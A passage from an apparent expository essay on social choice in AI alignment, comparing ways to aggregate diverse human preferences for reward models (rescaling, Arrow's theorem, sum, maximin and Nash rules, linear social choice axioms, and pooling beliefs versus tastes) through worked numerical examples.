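| C | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.15 |

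A wins if we average the raw scores. If we first rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, C wins.

Rescaling makes each of Omar's points worth 2.5 of Nora's, because her scores cover a range of 10 and his a range of 4, but other exchange rates are possible. If one of his points is worth k of hers, the totals are 10 for A, 4k for B and 4 + 3k for C. A has the highest total when k is below 2, C when it is between 2 and 4, and B when it is above 4. Any of the three options can therefore be best, and we cannot determine which from both people's features and weights, even if we know them perfectly.

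Rescaling scores to a range of 0 to 1 assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add an option D at (−30, 0), which Nora would hate and Omar would find no better than A. Nora's scores now run from −30 to 10, so her rescaled scores for A, B and C become 1, 0.75 and 0.85. Omar's stay the same. The sums are 1 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.6 for C, so B now wins, even though D was never a serious candidate and nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

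A developer could avoid the problem of units by keeping only each person's ranking. But Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which started modern social choice theory (the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision), limits how rankings can be combined. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists the theorem's conditions. A rule should work for any set of individual rankings and return a complete and consistent ranking. If everybody prefers A to B, the group should too. The group's order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that satisfy all of these conditions copy one person's ranking and ignore everybody else.

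The economist Amartya Sen later showed that knowing each person's scores does not help if the scores cannot be compared between people. The rescaling rule avoids this result only by violating the last condition, which is why D could determine the choice among the other three.

### Sum, maximin and Nash

A developer who assumes that people's scores are comparable can still combine them in several ways. The *sum rule* picks the option with the highest total (or average) score. The *maximin rule* picks the option whose lowest individual score is highest. The *Nash rule* multiplies people's scores and picks the option with the highest product.

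Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sum rule scores them equally because both average 2 per person. With two people, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so the Nash rule ranks the first response higher. Maximin does too, because the lowest value is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second.

The rules differ more when one side is larger. Suppose A gives Omar 1 point instead of 0, and we compare A with C in two populations.

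| Population | Sum | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Nora, one Omar | A wins, 11 to 7 | C wins, 12 to 10 | C wins, 3 to 1 |
| Nine Noras, one Omar | A wins, 91 to 39 | A wins, 1 billion to 786,432 | C wins, 3 to 1 |

The sum rule protects a minority only if its members have enough at stake to outweigh everyone else. Maximin protects Omar even if a million Noras each lose 6 points so that he can gain 2. It also gives control to whoever has the lowest scores, who may just be hard to please. The Nash rule is a compromise because it compares proportional gains and losses. Omar's score triples when C replaces A, while each Nora's falls by 60%, so a large enough majority outweighs him. But if Omar's score under A were zero, A's product of scores would also be zero, and he could block A alone.

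The Nash rule also has the advantage of needing no exchange rate between people, since doubling all of Omar's scores doubles every product and keeps the order the same. It does need a zero point. If we add 10 to all of Omar's scores in the original example, his choices stay the same, but the products become 100 for A, 0 for B and 52 for C, so A wins instead of C. Maximin is sensitive to this change and also to changes of unit.

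The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in value, so choices between responses cannot determine anyone's zero point. A developer has to set it, for instance at the value each person places on getting no answer. This is easier than finding an exchange rate, because people can compare a response with no answer. But the choice of baseline is still partly political, because someone who is badly off without the system has a low baseline and so appears to gain a lot from almost any response.

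Researchers have also calculated how much a developer can lose by not observing people's scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for the case where everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1 and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a consistency of η. When η is large, the response that ordinary reward fitting favours can have an average score about 1/η of the best response's, or less. No rule given one comparison per person can guarantee to keep this gap below a factor of about η/2. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves that factor. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons and, despite its name, doesn't multiply scores.

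These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The result also assumes a common unit, with 0 and 1 meaning the same for everybody.

### Linear social choice

One can also start from basic conditions that a combined objective should meet, rather than from a welfare rule. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) do this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, using the same model as LoRe and PReF, in which options have shared features and voters have personal weights. They also require the combined objective to be a single list of weights on those features, so that it applies to new responses, and they call this problem *linear social choice*.

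Their two main conditions are:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everybody prefers one response to another, the combined objective ranks it higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some list of weights can produce that ranking, the combined objective produces it too.

Standard reward fitting violates both. It can overrule even a unanimous preference. Suppose, for example, that two thirds of people have weights of 1 on length and 3 on formality, the remaining third have weights of −3 and −1, and everyone always picks the response they prefer.

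| Pair | First response's extra length | Extra formality | Its lead for the two thirds | Its lead for the third | Its lead in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.35 |

Two thirds of people pick the first response in pairs 1 and 2, and the Bradley–Terry model represents a two-to-one split as a score difference of 0.69. In pair 1, a one-unit difference in length accounts for the whole score difference, so length gets a weight of 0.69. In pair 2, a two-unit difference in formality accounts for it, so formality gets a weight of 0.35. Everybody prefers the first response in pair 3, which is shorter and more formal, but the fitted model scores it 0.69 − 0.35 = 0.35 points lower than the second (after rounding).

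These weights come from fitting only pairs 1 and 2. Adding pair 3 to the training data may not help. If pair 3 appears a tenth as often as each of the others, the model still scores the wrong response higher, by 0.06.

Ge and colleagues prove that the failure extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model to every convex loss function of the kind developers normally use. In their counterexample, everyone ranks all six responses, so collecting more answers from each person would not prevent the failure.

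Training on majority labels, as many developers do, satisfies majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a vote of 100 to 0. This does not matter in ordinary elections, where a rule can output any ranking. With shared features, some rankings are impossible, so the rule may have to rank some pair against the majority, and the labels don't show which pairs were unanimous.

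### A rule that satisfies both conditions

The rule that Ge and colleagues propose has the forbidding name *leximax Copeland subject to PO*. It works as follows:

1. Give each response its Copeland score (the number of head-to-head votes it wins).
2. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether some list of weights could rank it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If not, try the response with the next highest score.
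3. Keep that response in first place and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

Each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. The rule satisfies both conditions. It also guarantees that a response wins if a majority ranks it first, and that a winning response still wins if someone ranks it higher.

The rule determines only the order of the responses it has been given. Many lists of weights can produce the same order, but they may rank new responses differently or give different gaps between scores. Both differences matter when a developer trains a chatbot on the scores. Applying the rule also requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and few pairs of chatbot responses are judged by many people.

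The rule also assumes that each voter's ranking follows from some weights on the shared features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that if this assumption fails, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference, in which case the rule cannot fill first place and returns nothing. For example, if the shared features miss harm that everybody sees in medical answers, it may be impossible to represent people's unanimous preferences with weights on those features.

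Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add an adjustment, or *slack*, to each response's score:

r(o) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(o) + ε(o)

With enough slack, any ranking is possible, so the amount needed shows how badly the shared features fit what people want. The program searches for weights that need little slack and reverse few unanimous or majority preferences. The developer then uses only the weights, because the slack for a response that does not exist yet cannot be known.

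They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups discussing a political question. Each group of five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 groups at a time and represented each statement as 768 numbers from a language model.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit with shared weights | 2.24% | 22.71% |
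| Program with slack | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Standard fitting thus rarely overrules a unanimous group in practice, but it often overrules a majority. Both methods were scored on the same preferences they were fitted to. Having 768 weights for 2,000 statements leaves a lot of room to fit noise, so the second row probably overstates how well the program would do on new statements. Agreement among five people is also weak evidence that everyone agrees. If 80% of the public preferred one statement, five random people would all prefer it about a third of the time.

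### More flexible models and better-balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimous preferences can still lose when the reward model does more than add up features. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers. As long as the number of parameters is fixed, a large enough set of comparisons can force a compromise.

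Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a comparison by the difference between its two responses, which has a direction (which features differ, and in what proportions) and a length (how much they differ). Directions with more frequent or longer differences have more influence on the fit. If the differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the fitted weights respect every unanimous preference, including preferences between responses that nobody has compared. The only other requirement is that the voters do not all have the same priorities.

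In the example, the difference between the responses has a length of 2 in pair 2 and 1 in pair 1. If the developer divides every difference by its length before fitting, response length and formality both get a weight of 0.69, and any votes on pair 3 are enough to put the right response ahead. Normalizing the differences is easy, but covering all directions evenly is much harder with thousands of features, because responses written by language models differ mostly in a few ways. Both steps are needed, since Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that covering the directions evenly fails if the lengths of the differences vary.

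The same mathematics applies if written principles replace the human voters. For example, a company might train a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and toxicity and find that it gives a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

Even perfectly balanced data do not guarantee majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of people have one list of weights and 49% have another, majority consistency can require the combined objective to use the first list alone. If two people in a hundred then move from the first list to the second, the objective has to switch completely to the second. An objective between the two lists would often be more reasonable. Respect for unanimity is much harder to dispute, at least while everyone sees the same features.

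### Pooling beliefs and tastes separately

Agreement is less convincing when people reach it from incompatible beliefs. Suppose Pia and Rex both want a chatbot to recommend a new housing law. Pia wants more building in her city and believes the law would increase it, while Rex wants less building and believes the law would reduce it.

| | Weight on building | Effect they expect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
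| Pia | +1 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rex | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both people support the law with a score of 0.8. But a developer who pools the weights and the features separately gets a weight of 0 and an effect of 0, so the pooled score is 0 × 0 = 0. If the law also had a drawback that lowered each person's score by 0.1, both would still support it with a score of 0.7, but the pooled score would be −0.1, which means rejecting the law.

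The gap between the two methods has a simple formula:

average score = average weight × average feature + covariance

The covariance measures how much weights and features vary together across people. Here it is 0.8, because the person who wants more building also expects more of it. If people share either their weights or their features, the covariance is zero, and pooling the parts gives the same answer as averaging the scores. The two methods can disagree only when people differ in both. This could easily happen in practice, for example if people assume that those they care about most are also the most vulnerable, and so see the most harm to them.

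Economists have studied the problem in a more general form, in which beliefs are probabilities, tastes are utilities, and each person prefers whatever has the highest expected utility. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered a group that derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its utilities only from their utilities. They required the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share and to respect every unanimous preference. They proved that a group can do both only if one member dictates its beliefs. Even that would not be enough for Pia and Rex, because the score would still be 0 if the developer used Pia's belief about the effect of the law but averaged the weights.

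Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem remains even when beliefs and tastes need not be pooled separately. He required only that the group have some probabilities and utilities of its own, however it arrived at them. If the members' beliefs and tastes are both diverse enough, a group that respects all their unanimous preferences must adopt the beliefs and tastes of one member. Under a slightly stronger version of this unanimity requirement, even adopting one member's beliefs and tastes fails.

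A developer therefore has to give up either coherence or respect for people's agreement. If the system adds up people's finished scores, it follows the preferences they all share, but no single set of beliefs and tastes explains what it does. If it pools beliefs and tastes separately, it has a coherent view of the world but will sometimes do what nobody wants.

### Spurious unanimity

Mongin later argued that agreement does not deserve respect when people agree on a choice only because they disagree about both the facts and the goal. He called this *spurious unanimity*. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated it with two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −5, and each man puts his chance of winning at 85%, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel, which is better than the 0 he would get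 from staying at home. But one will win and the other will lose, so their payoffs will total −4 whoever is the better shot.

The housing law is similar. If it increases building by 0.8, it is worth 0.8 to Pia and −0.8 to Rex. If it reduces building by 0.8, the values are reversed. The total is 0 in both cases, which is also what separate pooling gives. Adding up their current scores gives 1.6, but that total would fall to 0 once they learned what the law does, so a developer who can see this in advance has little reason to count it.

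Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that a group should have to respect unanimous preferences only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. They proved that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of their probabilities. This is a good defence of separate pooling, which also lets a person have more say about facts than about goals. For example, a doctor's view of a drug's side effects could count for more than a layperson's, while both have an equal say in how much side effects matter. But the theorem does not determine how much influence each person should have, and the sum of utilities again needs a common unit.

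Averaging beliefs is also a poor substitute for finding out the truth. Pia and Rex's average forecast is that the law will do nothing, which neither of them believes. If good evidence exists on how such laws affect building, the developer should use it instead of the average.

The reply works best when the feature is a fact about the world. Suppose a chatbot writes a poem. Pia likes hopeful poems and finds this one hopeful, while Rex likes melancholy poems and finds it melancholy. The numbers can be the same as for the housing law, and separate pooling would again give the poem a score of 0. But neither of them is mistaken, and there may be nothing to discover about the poem that would make either of them like it less, so here the developer should add up the finished scores.

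Many of the features that matter for chatbots fall between these cases. Whether a medical answer will lead someone to take the wrong dose is mostly a question of fact, while whether it is disrespectful depends partly on how the reader experiences it. A developer could pool the first feature across people and leave the second personal, but would have to decide which features to treat as facts and be prepared to overrule people about them.

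### A feature that only a few people see

Suppose ten people consider a joke that a chatbot might post in a public forum. All ten get 2 points of amusement from it and give harm a weight of −1. Two of them recognise one phrase as a coded insult and rate its harm at 5, while the other eight rate it at 0. The two score the joke 2 − 5 = −3, and the eight score it 2.

The average score is (8 × 2 − 2 × 3) / 10 = 1, so the joke gets posted under the sum rule. Pooling weights and features separately gives the same result, because all ten people have the same weight on harm. But the joke should score −3 if the phrase is an insult and 2 if it is innocent, so a score of 1 is wrong either way. Averaging amounts to using the share of people who saw an insult, 20%, as the probability that there is one. If the probability that those two people are right is q, the expected score is 2 − 5q, which is negative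 whenever q is above 40%. Two people who know the phrase well could easily justify a q of 90%, however many others have never heard it.

A developer can often find out by explaining the phrase to the other eight and asking again. If they now see the insult, all ten will score the joke −3 and every rule will reject it. If they understand the explanation but still find the phrase harmless, more information is unlikely to settle the disagreement, and the outcome will depend on the welfare rule. The sum rule favors posting the joke, while maximin rejects it because the lowest score is −3 with the joke and 0 without it. The Nash rule, with posting nothing as its baseline, would also reject it, at least in the usual version, which excludes any option that leaves someone below the baseline.

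None of these rules can protect the two if the shared features leave out coded insults. The model could not represent their objection to this joke, and might estimate that all ten people score it 2. In that case the lowest estimated score would be 2, so maximin would favor posting the joke as much as the sum rule would. A developer who wants to protect minorities has to look for missing features before choosing a rule, for example by asking people why they rejected a response that nearly everyone else liked.

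If the chatbot instead talked to each person privately, it could tell the joke to the eight and not to the two. It would then not need to put their scores on a common scale or have a rule for adding them up.
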